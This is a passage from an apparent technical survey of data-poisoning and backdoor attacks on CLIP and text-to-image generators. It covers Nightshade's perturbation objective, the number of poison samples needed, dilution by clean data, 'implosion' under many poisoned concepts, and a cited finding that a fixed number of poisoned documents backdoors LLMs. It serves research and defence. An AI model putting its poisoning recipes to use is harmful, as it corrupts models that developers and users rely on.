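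*BadCLIP++* (2026) targets repair rather than detection, claiming that its backdoors persist through fine-tuning. Earlier results make this believable. Most of Yao and colleagues' attacks on single photos survived CleanCLIP, and plain fine-tuning with the CLIP loss had almost no effect even on a simple patch backdoor. How much this matters in practice depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who publishes a tampered model can rehearse the victim's fine-tuning first, unlike one who only adds data. Filtering the data and training again avoids the problem, because the new model never learns most of the poison, but only a developer who has the original data and can pay for a second training run can do this.

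## Why can a hundred images corrupt one concept in an image generator?

Text-to-image generators train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but in 2023 Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago argued that an attacker doesn't need millions of poison samples to change what a generator draws. Their attack, Nightshade, corrupts one concept at a time, such as "dog", so the poison competes only with the images that teach the model about dogs. They presented it at a security conference in 2024, and Shan (2025) covers it in a chapter of his dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*.

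Because Nightshade doesn't use a trigger, anyone who asks the poisoned model for a dog may get a picture of something else, while requests for chairs or castles still work. The effect is therefore wider than targeted poisoning of a single photo but much narrower than availability poisoning.

### How few images teach each concept

Nightshade measured concept sparsity in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of 600 million image-caption pairs from LAION-5B. It treated the nouns in the captions as concepts and counted the pairs related to each one.

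The simplest measure is word frequency, the share of pairs whose caption contains the word itself. It was below 0.04%, or 240,000 images, for over 92% of the concepts. Words that people often type into image generators aren't much more common. Ten popular words from prompts for Midjourney, a commercial generator, had an average word frequency of 0.07%, and six were at or below 0.04%.

Word frequency leaves out some relevant images, because a model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy". Semantic frequency adds the pairs for related concepts. The team counted two concepts as related if their CLIP text embeddings were less than 4.8 apart, a cutoff based on the distances between synonyms. Even with these pairs included, semantic frequency was below 0.2%, or 1.2 million images, for over 92% of concepts.

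Semantic frequency gives a better idea of how much clean data the poison has to overcome. For example, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion could imitate the face of the actor Thandiwe Newton surprisingly well, although the dataset had only 172 images of her under that name. It had another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gave the two names nearly identical embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

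Both counts may still overstate the clean data. Verma and colleagues found that a named person or artist's style appeared in only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned it. The figure could be quite different for ordinary objects.

Their main result is an estimate of how many training images a generator needs before it can imitate a face or an art style. Training many generators on different numbers of images would have cost too much, so they used existing ones. They picked 400 concepts in each of four groups and estimated how often each appeared in the training data. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each concept, measured how closely these resembled real pictures of it, and looked for the number of training images at which the resemblance rose sharply.

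| Generator | Classical art styles | Modern art styles | Politicians | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 | 198 | 234 | 364 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 | 369 | 527 |

Stable Diffusion 1.x models trained on 2.3 billion pairs and Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5.85 billion, yet a few hundred images were enough for a model to learn a new face or style. A few hundred poison samples could plausibly also teach a model a new meaning for a word. The comparison is imperfect because poison images for a word like "dog" must displace an established meaning, which a little-known politician's name doesn't have. The estimates also come from comparing different people and styles in finished models, and Verma and colleagues had to assume that every image of a concept contributes equally.

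### Pairing the word with the wrong pictures

The Nightshade paper begins with a dirty-label attack. The attacker chooses a concept C to corrupt and a destination concept A that the model should draw in its place. If C is "dog" and A is "cat", the attacker pairs captions that mention dogs with pictures of cats. Each pair trains the noise-predicting network to steer the image towards a cat whenever the text contains "dog".

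The attack also worked on SDXL, but it took more samples. SDXL's pictures for "dog" were clearly wrong with 1,000 poison samples but still looked normal with 500. A typical concept has at most 240,000 images, and 1,000 is less than half a percent of that maximum, so the result supports the argument about concept sparsity.

This simple attack is inefficient. A caption such as "a man walks his dog past a café" contains several nouns, and training spreads the effect of the mismatched picture over all of them. Ordinary cat photos also differ in pose, background and lighting, so the poison samples give the model partly conflicting examples of what "dog" should look like. The mismatch is also obvious to anyone who looks at a pair, and a developer who replaces web captions with machine-written ones would correct it automatically.

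### How Nightshade gets more out of each image

Nightshade's poison consists of real pictures of dogs with matching captions. The attacker must be able to get some image-caption pairs into the training data and needs a public text-to-image model to compute the poison, but doesn't need access to the victim's model or training code. Preparing the poison takes three steps.

1. **Captions.** The attacker collects image-caption pairs that mention C and ranks the captions by how similar their embeddings are to that of the concept. Captions that are mostly about dogs rank highest. The attacker then samples from the top of the list, so that a defender can't easily reconstruct the same selection.
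2. **Anchor images.** The attacker asks a clean generator several times for "a photo of cat". These pictures are more alike than cat photos from the web, because one model drew them from one short prompt.
3. **Perturbation.** The attacker changes each dog picture slightly so that the model's internal representation of it moves towards that of an anchor image.

The last step solves the following problem for each picture:

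$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x_t+\delta) - F(x^a)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\; 0\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the dog picture that belongs to caption t, δ is the change to its pixels, $x^a$ is the anchor image of a cat, and F is the network that turns an image into the features a generator learns from. The first term shrinks as the features of the altered picture get closer to those of the anchor image. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, and p is the largest difference the attacker will accept, set at 0.07. A change with an LPIPS of 0.06 adds no penalty, but one with an LPIPS of 0.10 adds a penalty of 0.03α, which pushes the optimisation towards a less visible change.

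A latent diffusion model is vulnerable to this trick because its noise-predicting network receives only the latent, not the pixels. If the latent of a dog picture has moved towards that of a cat, the network learns to associate the word "dog" with cat-like features, even though a person checking the dataset sees a dog with a correct caption.

It is less certain how far the features move. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that Nightshade's changes stay closely tied to the picture's original content, an effect they call "structured feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation". But they studied how a model built to detect and remove such perturbations represents the altered images, not how a generator does, so their finding doesn't rule out a larger shift in the features that matter for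 training. It does help explain why software can spot the images, as the University of Cambridge reports for a tool called LightShed.

### Why the poison samples have to agree

Attackers choose short, focused captions and similar anchor images because training adds up small adjustments. Suppose a single number w describes what the model draws for "dog", where 0 means a dog and 1 means a cat. Each image captioned "dog" has its own value y and pulls w towards y with a force of y − w.

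Clean dog images have an average value of 0 but vary with breed, background and careless captions. Let their standard deviation be 1. If the model starts at w = 0 and trains on 10,000 clean images, their pulls mostly cancel, leaving a random remainder of roughly √10,000, or 100, in either direction. A hundred poison samples with y = 1 all pull the same way, for a total of 100, which matches the remainder even though they are only 1% as numerous as the clean images. If half of the poison samples pointed to cats (y = 1) and half the opposite way (y = −1), their pulls would cancel too.

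Verma and colleagues found a similar effect with faces. Generators sometimes imitated celebrities poorly despite having many training images of them, because most of those images also showed other people. Cacee Cobb, for example, appeared in 706 images but was alone in only six. Politicians had about twice as many single-person images as celebrities, which may be why a model could imitate them after fewer images. Generators evidently learn a concept from fewer examples when the pictures and captions focus on it, and an attacker can make every poison sample this way.

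Consistency alone can't explain the attack. As w rises, the clean images pull it back, and it settles at the average of all the values. With 10,000 clean images and 100 poison samples, that average is about 0.01, so the model still generates a dog. For the model to generate a cat, the poison samples must outnumber the relevant clean images in that round of training, or each must have much more influence than a clean image. The experiments suggest that both happen.

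### Results on four generators

The Nightshade paper tests its attack on four generators. One is a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, are pretrained models from 2022 and 2023. For these, the paper simulates continued training, in which a developer updates a finished model on newly collected data, by training them further on 100,000 clean images plus the poison.

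The experiments covered 121 poisoned concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles) and measured attack success in two ways. In the automatic test, a CLIP classifier decided whether each generated picture showed the concept in the prompt or the attacker's destination concept, and the success rate was the share classified as the destination. In the human test, people rated how accurately each picture matched its prompt, and a poor rating counted as a success. The two tests aren't equivalent, since an unrecognizable blur would count as a success in the human test without resembling the destination.

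The attack succeeded in 70% to 80% of cases with 50 poison samples and in more than 84% with 200. For SDXL, the paper reports that fewer than 100 samples were enough to control what the model drew for a concept. The simple attack had needed close to 1,000 on the same model, so the optimisation reduced the number of samples needed by about a factor of ten.

The cross-attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that each word influences, support the idea that the poison changed the word's meaning. In a model poisoned to replace hats with bananas, the map for "hat" lit up over a banana. In another poisoned model, the map for "handbag" lit up over a fork. Both models still used the word to decide what to draw and where, but they had learned the wrong object.

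The interpretation of these numbers depends heavily on how much clean data the experiments used. The team estimated that the three pretrained models had already been trained on about 986,000 related images for the average concept, out of roughly 600 million. If the new data had the same proportion, 100,000 clean images would include only about 160 related ones. Two hundred poison samples would outnumber them. Fifty would not, but each would need only slightly more than three times the influence of a clean image for the poison to outweigh the clean data in the simple model above.

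The 986,000 earlier images offered less protection than one might expect from so many, because continued training doesn't reuse them. Their influence remains only in the model's weights, which change as it trains on the new data.

Outnumbering can't explain the attack's success on the generator that the team trained from scratch. Its million training pairs included about 2,260 related clean images for the average concept, so in the simple model each of 200 poison samples would have to count for more than 11 clean ones. That is conceivable, because many of the 2,260 images have captions that are about neighbouring concepts or mention the concept only in passing, while every poison sample links the same word to the same wrong concept. A real network doesn't take simple averages, so ratios like this give only a rough sense of how much extra influence Nightshade's samples need.

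Developers who train on far more clean data at once would presumably dilute the poison more, and then the attacker would need more samples.

### Poison made with a different model

An attacker usually doesn't know which generator will train on the poison, so the team also tested poison made with one model against the others. With 200 poison samples, the success rate ranged from 72% to 96% across the pairings, including those where the attacker and victim used the same model. Poison made with SDXL transferred best. The team suggested that a better generator extracts features that other models are more likely to share.

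Some of the same researchers have since been more pessimistic about whether poison transfers between models. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write that clean-label poison computed for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models", because an effective perturbation depends on the feature space of the model being trained. They say this while explaining why they chose another kind of attack.

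For the four models in the Nightshade experiments, measured success rates of 72% and above should outweigh that general expectation. But three of them are latent diffusion models of closely related design, so their features may overlap more than those of an older and a newer generator would. The fourth, DeepFloyd IF, removes noise from small pixel images instead of latents. If poison made with a latent diffusion model works on it, a shifted latent can't fully explain why Nightshade works.

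### Damage to neighbouring words

Poisoning "dog" also corrupts images of puppies and wolves, and poisoning "fantasy art" also affects images of dragons and images in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter. This is probably because the text encoder gives "dog" and "puppy" similar vectors, so a change that makes "dog" produce cats also affects "puppy".

Nightshade measured this spread by poisoning SDXL and testing prompts for 2,000 concepts, grouped by the distance between their embeddings and the poisoned concept's. Semantic frequency uses the same kind of distance, and there anything closer than 4.8 counted as related. The table gives the average success rate in the CLIP test.

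| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poison samples | 200 poison samples | 300 poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 200 poison samples, the five closest concepts were almost as corrupted as the poisoned one. The next 13 were only slightly less corrupted, and the 52 after that were wrong about a third of the time. Increasing the poison from 100 to 300 samples raised the success rate by 12 percentage points on the poisoned concept, but by 33 points on concepts at a distance of 6 to 9.

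The 5% for distant concepts hardly changed with the amount of poison, so it probably reflects pictures that the generator or the CLIP classifier would have got wrong without any poison. Poisoning one concept therefore left the vast majority of the model's vocabulary unaffected, but this is no longer true when attackers poison many concepts at once.

The poison's spread to related concepts helps an attacker who wants to make a subject unusable, because a user can't get around the poison by typing "puppy" instead of "dog". The spread hinders an attacker who wants a precise change that nobody notices, because twenty broken concepts are easier to discover than one. A developer who found several wrong pictures of related animals would also have a good idea of where to look for the poison.

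The spread of damage to related concepts is another reason to prefer semantic frequency as a measure of how much clean data the attacker must overcome. Because poison for "dog" can damage "puppy", clean pictures of puppies should also help repair "dog".

### What is known about newer generators

The newest pretrained model in the Nightshade experiments is SDXL, released in mid-2023. Generators have changed considerably since then, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments on a newer architecture. Shan's August 2025 dissertation reports the attack on the same four models.

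The closest test on a later generator comes from the same university. Wu and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, and report success rates of 94% to 99% on the poisoned prompts. In one example, a model asked for a cow drew sunflowers. Their method alters a picture so that the software that captions the training data describes it wrongly. The generator then trains on a picture with a false caption, much as in the simple attack with cats and dogs.

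This is fairly good evidence that a small number of samples can still redefine a concept in a newer generator design. It is only weak evidence on whether Nightshade itself would work on FLUX, because the images in this attack actually show the wrong object and the poison doesn't have to shift the generator's features. FLUX also uses a different autoencoder from Stable Diffusion's, so perturbations computed for the older models may not carry over.

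## Does a larger clean dataset dilute the poison?

Suppose 300 poison samples corrupt a model trained on 3 million image-caption pairs. If success depends on the number of poison samples, 300 would also corrupt a model trained on 3 billion pairs. If it depends on their share of the data, the attacker would need 300,000. Published experiments support both possibilities, probably because clean data only counteracts poison that it contradicts.

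The simple model of the word "dog" from the discussion of Nightshade shows why. Suppose that C clean images teach the model what "dog" means, and that each of p poison samples has as much influence as k clean images. Training then settles at

$$w = \frac{kp}{kp + C}$$

where 0 means a dog and 1 means a cat. If the model starts drawing cats once w passes ½, the attacker needs at least C/k poison samples. The number grows in proportion to the clean images of dogs, while clean images of anything else make no difference.

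Backdoor triggers are different because no clean image contains them. C is therefore zero, and under the formula the attacker has full control however large the dataset is. The attack still depends on whether training includes enough poison samples for the model to learn the trigger.

### A fixed number of patches

Carlini and Terzis tested this with their corner-patch backdoor by training CLIP models on 50,000 to 3 million pairs while keeping the number of poison samples fixed. They trained eight models for each setting. With 300 poison samples, the backdoor z-score stayed about the same even as the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poison samples, the score was just as high up to a million pairs but dropped at 2 million and 3 million. They concluded that once the poison samples appear often enough, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

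The results fit a minimum poisoning rate equally well. The attack worked at every tested rate of 0.0075% or more, including 75 samples in 1 million pairs and 300 in 3 million. It weakened at the only two lower rates tested, 0.00375% and 0.0025%. If the minimum is between 0.00375% and 0.0075%, 300 samples would start to fail at between 4 million and 8 million pairs, which is more than the largest dataset in the experiment. The z-score also can't rise much above 6, so it would look flat at rates above such a minimum.

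Longer gaps between poison samples could explain the drop. With 75 poison samples and batches of 1,024 pairs, one appears about every 13 batches in a dataset of 1 million pairs, but only about every 39 batches in one of 3 million. The longer gap gives the model more time to lose what it learned from one sample before the next arrives.

Yao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but kept the poisoning rate fixed. Their attack's success rose quickly with size and then levelled off, which they took as support for the view that the number of samples matters. The rise does suggest that the rate alone doesn't decide the outcome. But the number of poison samples grew along with the clean data, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed number would still work as clean data is added. A larger dataset also meant more training steps, which could have helped the attack by itself.

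Poison samples beyond what an attack needs seem to add little. In Yao and colleagues' experiments on 1 million pairs, success against a single photo levelled off at 35 captions. *Phantasia* (2026) reports a similar plateau for a backdoor in vision-language models. Increasing the poisoned fine-tuning samples from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the attack's success rate only from 73.07% to 73.27% on questions about pictures, and from 20.42% to 20.51% on picture captions. The attack had therefore reached its limit by 1,000 samples, but the experiment did not test dilution because it did not vary the clean data.

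The best evidence that poisoning takes a near-constant number of samples comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) likewise reports that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned samples matters and their share of the dataset doesn't.

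### One photo among 400 million pairs

Carlini and colleagues ran a much larger test on LAION-400M, the dataset whose expired domains they had priced. Buying those domains gives no control over the captions, so they looked for captions that already suited the attack. They chose ten ImageNet classes, such as "apple", and for each found 1,000 image-caption pairs whose caption contained the class name and whose image was on a domain for sale. In their own copy of the data, they replaced all 1,000 images for each class with the same unrelated picture. The domains for all ten classes would have cost at most $1,000.

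They then trained one CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder for 32 passes over the data. Its zero-shot classifier gave the attacker's label to six of the ten chosen pictures. Each picture's 1,000 copies made up 0.00025% of the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues poisoned the same model with a second attack, aimed at the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. This filter measures how close an image's CLIP embedding is to those of a list of unsafe concepts. The researchers paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions from images that LAION's metadata marks as unsafe. The filter wrongly flagged about nine of the ten pictures. The two attacks together used 20,000 images, or 0.005% of the data.

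The next table compares the first of these attacks with earlier ones that also tried to relabel a single photo.

| Study | Training pairs | Poison samples per photo | Poisoning rate per photo | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | about 40% of attempts |
| Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | about 20% of attempts |
| Carlini and colleagues | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 photos |
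| Yao and colleagues | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 23 of 24 photos |

Success follows the poisoning rate more closely than the number of poison samples. If only the number mattered, 1,000 copies should have worked far better than 35. A plausible reason is that a photo of a dog resembles thousands of other dog photos with accurate captions, which pull its embedding back towards "dog". A larger dataset contains more of these photos but no more pictures with the attacker's patch.

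This is weak evidence, though, because the experiments differ in much more than dataset size. Carlini and colleagues had to use existing captions, some of which probably mentioned the class only in passing, while Yao and colleagues wrote theirs for the attack. The encoders and the length of training differed too. Six successes in ten photos are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Carlini and colleagues also tried only one number of copies, 1,000, so 100 might have worked as well. Their experiment does show that a cheap attack can work on a dataset over 100 times larger than Conceptual Captions, even when the attacker doesn't control the captions.

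### Concepts in an image generator

Clean data clearly dilutes the poison when the attacker wants to change what a generator draws for an ordinary word. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) started from the model trained from scratch on 1 million pairs and added more clean images related to the poisoned concept. The number of poison samples needed for a success rate above 90% rose linearly with the number of related clean images and was, on average, 2% of that number. In the simple model above, each Nightshade image therefore has about as much influence as 50 clean ones.

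They also tried the simple attack, which pairs captions with the wrong pictures, on 15 objects that ranged from rare to common in the data. It worked better on the rarer ones. Success correlated strongly with semantic frequency, which includes images of related concepts, and only weakly with how often the word itself appeared in captions.

The 2% figure may be a little low. The average concept has 2,260 related images in the original million pairs, and 2% of that is 45 poison samples, but 50 samples succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time.

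Shan and colleagues measured semantic frequencies in the 600 million pairs of LAION-Aesthetic, though they did not train a generator from scratch on a web-scale dataset. Applying the 2% figure to these frequencies gives a rough idea of what an attacker would need.

| Concept | Semantic frequency | Related pairs among 600 million | Poison samples at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
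| fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,640 |
| dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

The last column is extrapolated to a dataset 600 times larger than the one tested, and the relationship may not stay linear that far. A generator can learn a new face or style from a few hundred images, so the millionth picture of a face may add little resistance to the poison. In that case, the larger numbers in the table are too high. They would be too low if the attack needs more than 2% even at the tested size.

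For a given word, the required poisoning rate would stay the same as the dataset grew. Replacing "dragon" would take about 0.002% of the data at any size, so doubling the dataset would double the number of poison samples needed. Although 0.002% is a tiny share, 12,480 poison samples is over a hundred times the 100 that made Nightshade well known.

Popular words would be harder to poison than most. Six of the ten common prompt words that Shan and colleagues listed have a semantic frequency above 0.2%, which few other concepts reach. The average concept in their experiments has 986,000 related images in the pretraining data and would require almost 20,000 poison samples.

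An attack on every prompt competes with even more clean data. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poison that makes SDXL add a logo to its pictures whatever the user asks for. The main experiments used poisoning rates of 25%, 50% and 100%. A low rate was enough when the attacker put a common phrase such as "high quality, 4K" in the poisoned captions or added the logo only to pictures of backpacks. This fits the simple model, since every picture without a logo weakens the general attack, but only backpack pictures without a logo weaken the narrow one.

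### Why updating a finished model looks easier

Shan and colleagues poisoned models such as SDXL with about 100 samples during continued training on only 100,000 new pairs. The word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions, so an update with the same mix would include about 50 pairs with "dragon" in the caption, or about 100 if related concepts are counted. A hundred poison samples would be twice the number of "dragon" pairs and about equal to the number that includes related concepts. The paper's appendix gives the update size as 50,000 pairs, which would halve both counts of clean pairs.

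The simple attack is further evidence that images from earlier training offer little protection. In the CLIP test, 1,000 mismatched pairs gave a success rate of 92% on the from-scratch model and more than 90% on the pretrained models, which had been trained on over 400 times as many related images. The pretrained models were somewhat harder to corrupt with less poison. It took 750 pairs to reach 85% on them, compared with 500 pairs to reach 77% on the from-scratch model. This gap is small compared with the difference in clean data.

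The size of the update therefore matters more than the size of the original dataset. If a developer updated a model on 100 million pairs instead, about 104,000 of them would relate to dragons, and the 2% figure would imply about 2,080 poison samples. Mixing some of the old training data into each update should help in the same way.

Continued training doesn't make every kind of poisoning easier. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) examines whether a generator can learn to reproduce a faint trigger pattern in its images. The attack worked well on a small diffusion model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly gave a success rate of only 2.5%. According to the paper, pretrained models resist new fine-grained patterns, the autoencoder's compression blurs them, and the denoising process smooths away what is left. Nightshade requires a smaller change, because the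 model can already draw a cat and only has to learn to draw one in response to a different word.

### When the poison stops coming

A developer may keep updating a model after an attacker stops publishing poison. Shan and colleagues simulated this by poisoning Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then training it further on clean pairs drawn at random from LAION-5B. The attack's success rate fell as they added clean data but was still 84% after 200,000 pairs.

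The test was fairly mild, because few of those pairs were related to the poisoned concept. At the average frequency of the 121 concepts, 200,000 random pairs would include about 330 related ones, fewer than the 500 poison samples. The attacker had also used five times the 100 samples that Shan and colleagues describe as enough. Recent data strongly influences a generator, as the success of such small amounts of poison in continued training shows, so clean images should have the advantage once the poisoning stops. A developer who made much larger updates might therefore remove the effect, but the experiment was too small to tell.

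A trigger backdoor should last longer because updates from clean data don't contradict it. Bansal and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in CLIP, and further training on clean pairs hardly weakened it.

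## What happens when many concepts are poisoned at once?

A few poisoning attacks on the same generator don't interfere with each other. Shan and colleagues poisoned one model with 100 Nightshade samples per concept, so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionism. A prompt that mentioned both produced a cat in an impressionist-looking style. This is unsurprising given concept sparsity, because attacks on two unrelated words compete with mostly different training images.

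Poisoning hundreds of concepts at once damages the whole model. Shan and colleagues picked random nouns from the training data, made 100 poison samples for each, and tested the result on 20,000 COCO captions using two standard measures. The alignment score is the CLIP similarity between a generated picture and its prompt, so higher is better. The FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, so lower is better.

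| Poisoned concepts | SDXL, alignment | SDXL, FID | Trained from scratch, alignment | Trained from scratch, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.22 | 44.2 |

For comparison, AttnGAN, a generator from 2017, scored 0.26 and 35.5, and a program that outputs random noise scored 0.20 and 49.4. With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL had moved about 70% of the way from its clean scores to those of noise on both measures. Its pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell" were noticeably worse, though the attack had not targeted those prompts. With 500 to 1,000 poisoned concepts, the pictures looked like random noise.

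Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each takes 25,000 poison samples. SDXL's update included at most 100,000 clean pairs, so at least a fifth of the new data was poison. The model trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned concepts to reach the same alignment score of 0.24, and their poison samples made up about 5% of its data. The result resembles availability poisoning, but these rates are well below the near-total poisoning that seems necessary to spoil a self-supervised encoder.

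The spread of damage to neighbouring words probably accounts for some of this. When a single concept was poisoned in SDXL, 100 poison samples spoiled the pictures for roughly 1% of other concepts, beyond the errors a clean model makes. If 250 poisoned concepts were spread evenly over the vocabulary, an average word would be damaged by two or three of them. But this spread should produce wrong objects, such as cats for "puppy", and doesn't by itself explain noise.

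### Alignment difficulty

In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the group that made Nightshade, proposed an explanation for the collapse, which they call "implosion". They treat training as matching two large graphs, one of text embeddings and one of image embeddings. In each graph, links show how similar the embeddings are. The training pairs are the known matches, from which the generator's cross-attention layers have to learn which visual features belong to every other prompt.

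Two rules of thumb help with the matching. A caption should go with a picture it already resembles on some general measure, and similar captions should go with similar pictures. Alignment difficulty (AD) measures how badly a training set T breaks these rules:

$$\text{AD}(T) = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

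Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the image and text embeddings of pair i, N is the number of pairs, and each D is a distance between 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues calculated the distances with CLIP and set the weight λ to 0.8.

Suppose a dataset has two dog pictures and two cat pictures, all correctly captioned, and distances are 0 within a subject and 1 between subjects. Its AD is 0. If someone replaces one dog picture with a cat picture and keeps the caption, one pair in four no longer matches, so the first average is 0.25. The new picture is close to the other cat pictures although its caption is far from theirs, and far from the remaining dog picture although their captions agree. Six of the 16 combinations in the second sum therefore disagree, which gives 0.375. The AD is now 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.375, or 0.275.

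Poisoning a single concept hardly changes the AD of a large dataset. Forty poison samples among 50,000 pairs can raise it by only about 0.0006. Ding and colleagues infer that the model can learn the poisoned data as easily as clean data, so it learns a false meaning for one word and keeps the correct meanings of the others.

With hundreds of poisoned concepts, the false pairs start to interfere with each other and with clean pairs. For example, the poison might pair "dog" with buses, "puppy" with chandeliers and "wolf" with forks. The three words have similar text embeddings, so the model has to map nearly identical inputs to unrelated pictures, while the clean images still associate all three with animals. Ding and colleagues conjecture that past some point a model can't fit all of these pairs and learns a weighted average instead. The average of a bus, a chandelier and a dog in feature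 space needn't correspond to a picture of anything, so a prompt would lead to what they call "undefined" visual features.

They prove only that, if the clean samples of different concepts are fully separated, some arrangement of the poison makes AD rise with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that a high AD leads to collapse but haven't proved it, and they acknowledge that they can't calculate the AD at which collapse would happen.

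### Testing the explanation

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs. They drew the poisoned concepts from 500 common nouns and gave each concept 40 poison samples with one randomly chosen target. They then generated pictures for 1,000 nouns, including 500 from a separate list that they never poisoned. They counted a picture as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded a cutoff that 90% of the clean model's pictures pass. The table gives the accuracy on unpoisoned nouns.

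| Poisoned concepts | AD, dirty-label | Accuracy, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Accuracy, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.441 | 90% | 0.441 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.470 | 66% | 0.446 | 72% |
| 250 | 0.515 | 44% | 0.453 | 63% |
| 500 | 0.592 | 34% | 0.465 | 55% |

Several predictions held. AD rose with the number of poisoned concepts and accuracy fell. Clean-label poison, which raises AD less, did less damage for the same number of concepts. Poisoning one concept changed what the model drew for that word and had minimal effect on others. Poisoning 500 less common nouns gave almost the same AD as poisoning the 500 most common ones (0.599 and 0.592), and the share of usable pictures for a third group of nouns was also similar, at 39% and 38%. The cross-attention maps for unpoisoned words such as "balloon" became scattered noise, which fits the idea that those words no longer referred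 to anything in particular. A model trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs also deteriorated, though its accuracy on unpoisoned nouns fell less, from 76% to 52%.

The damage also affected poisoned and unpoisoned nouns almost equally: with 100 concepts poisoned by dirty-label samples, the model was accurate on 64% of pictures for poisoned nouns and 66% for unpoisoned ones. Forty samples per concept evidently did more to reduce the model's accuracy on nouns in general than to redirect the chosen words.

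AD is less useful for comparing different kinds of poison. Clean-label poison on 500 concepts had a lower AD than dirty-label poison on 100 concepts (0.465 against 0.470), yet it left the model less accurate (55% against 66%). A likely reason is that CLIP still classifies a perturbed dog picture as a dog, so the picture and its caption are a good match by AD, even though the generator's autoencoder gives the picture the features of something else.

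AD, as calculated here, also doesn't depend on the model, but the same data had very different effects on newer generators. With 100 poisoned concepts, only 29% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures passed a test of visual quality, down from 95%, and many were a single block of colour. SDXL's accuracy on unpoisoned nouns fell to 57%, compared with 66% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ding and colleagues suspect that the newer models' autoencoders handle unfamiliar features poorly, but they didn't test this.

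A bigger problem is that the experiments increase the number of poisoned concepts and the total amount of poison together. Each extra concept brought 40 more poison samples, so with 500 concepts the poison made up 40% of the training data. Ding and colleagues call this a weak attack because each concept gets so few samples, but the total is large. The first term of AD would rise just as much if all 20,000 samples attacked a single word with equally poor matches.

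Ding and colleagues' results on two smaller datasets suggest that the variety of concepts matters too. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and each poisoned class received 3,000 mislabelled pictures. Accuracy on the unpoisoned classes fell from 96% to 62% with two classes poisoned but was 68% with six, even though the share of poison had grown from 11% to 26%. They conclude that the model didn't implode, probably because ten words leave few associations to learn. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, accuracy on unpoisoned classes fell from 74% to 57% with 50 poisoned classes and to 19% with 100, when every picture in the small fine-tuning set was mislabelled. A cleaner test would spread the same number of poison samples over 10, 100 and 500 concepts.

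### Five hundred backdoors without a collapse

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, found a way to put hundreds of false associations into a generator without breaking it. Their attackers fine-tune a model and pass it on, so they control the training rather than only adding data. Each association needs a trigger. In one example, the model draws sunglasses for "sunglass" as usual, but draws a sandwich when a certain rare word comes before it.

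Eight attackers modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, planting a total of 500 associations. On LAION prompts, the triggers worked 95.1% of the time, as measured with CLIP. Ordinary prompts still produced matching pictures 93.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the clean model, and the FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1.

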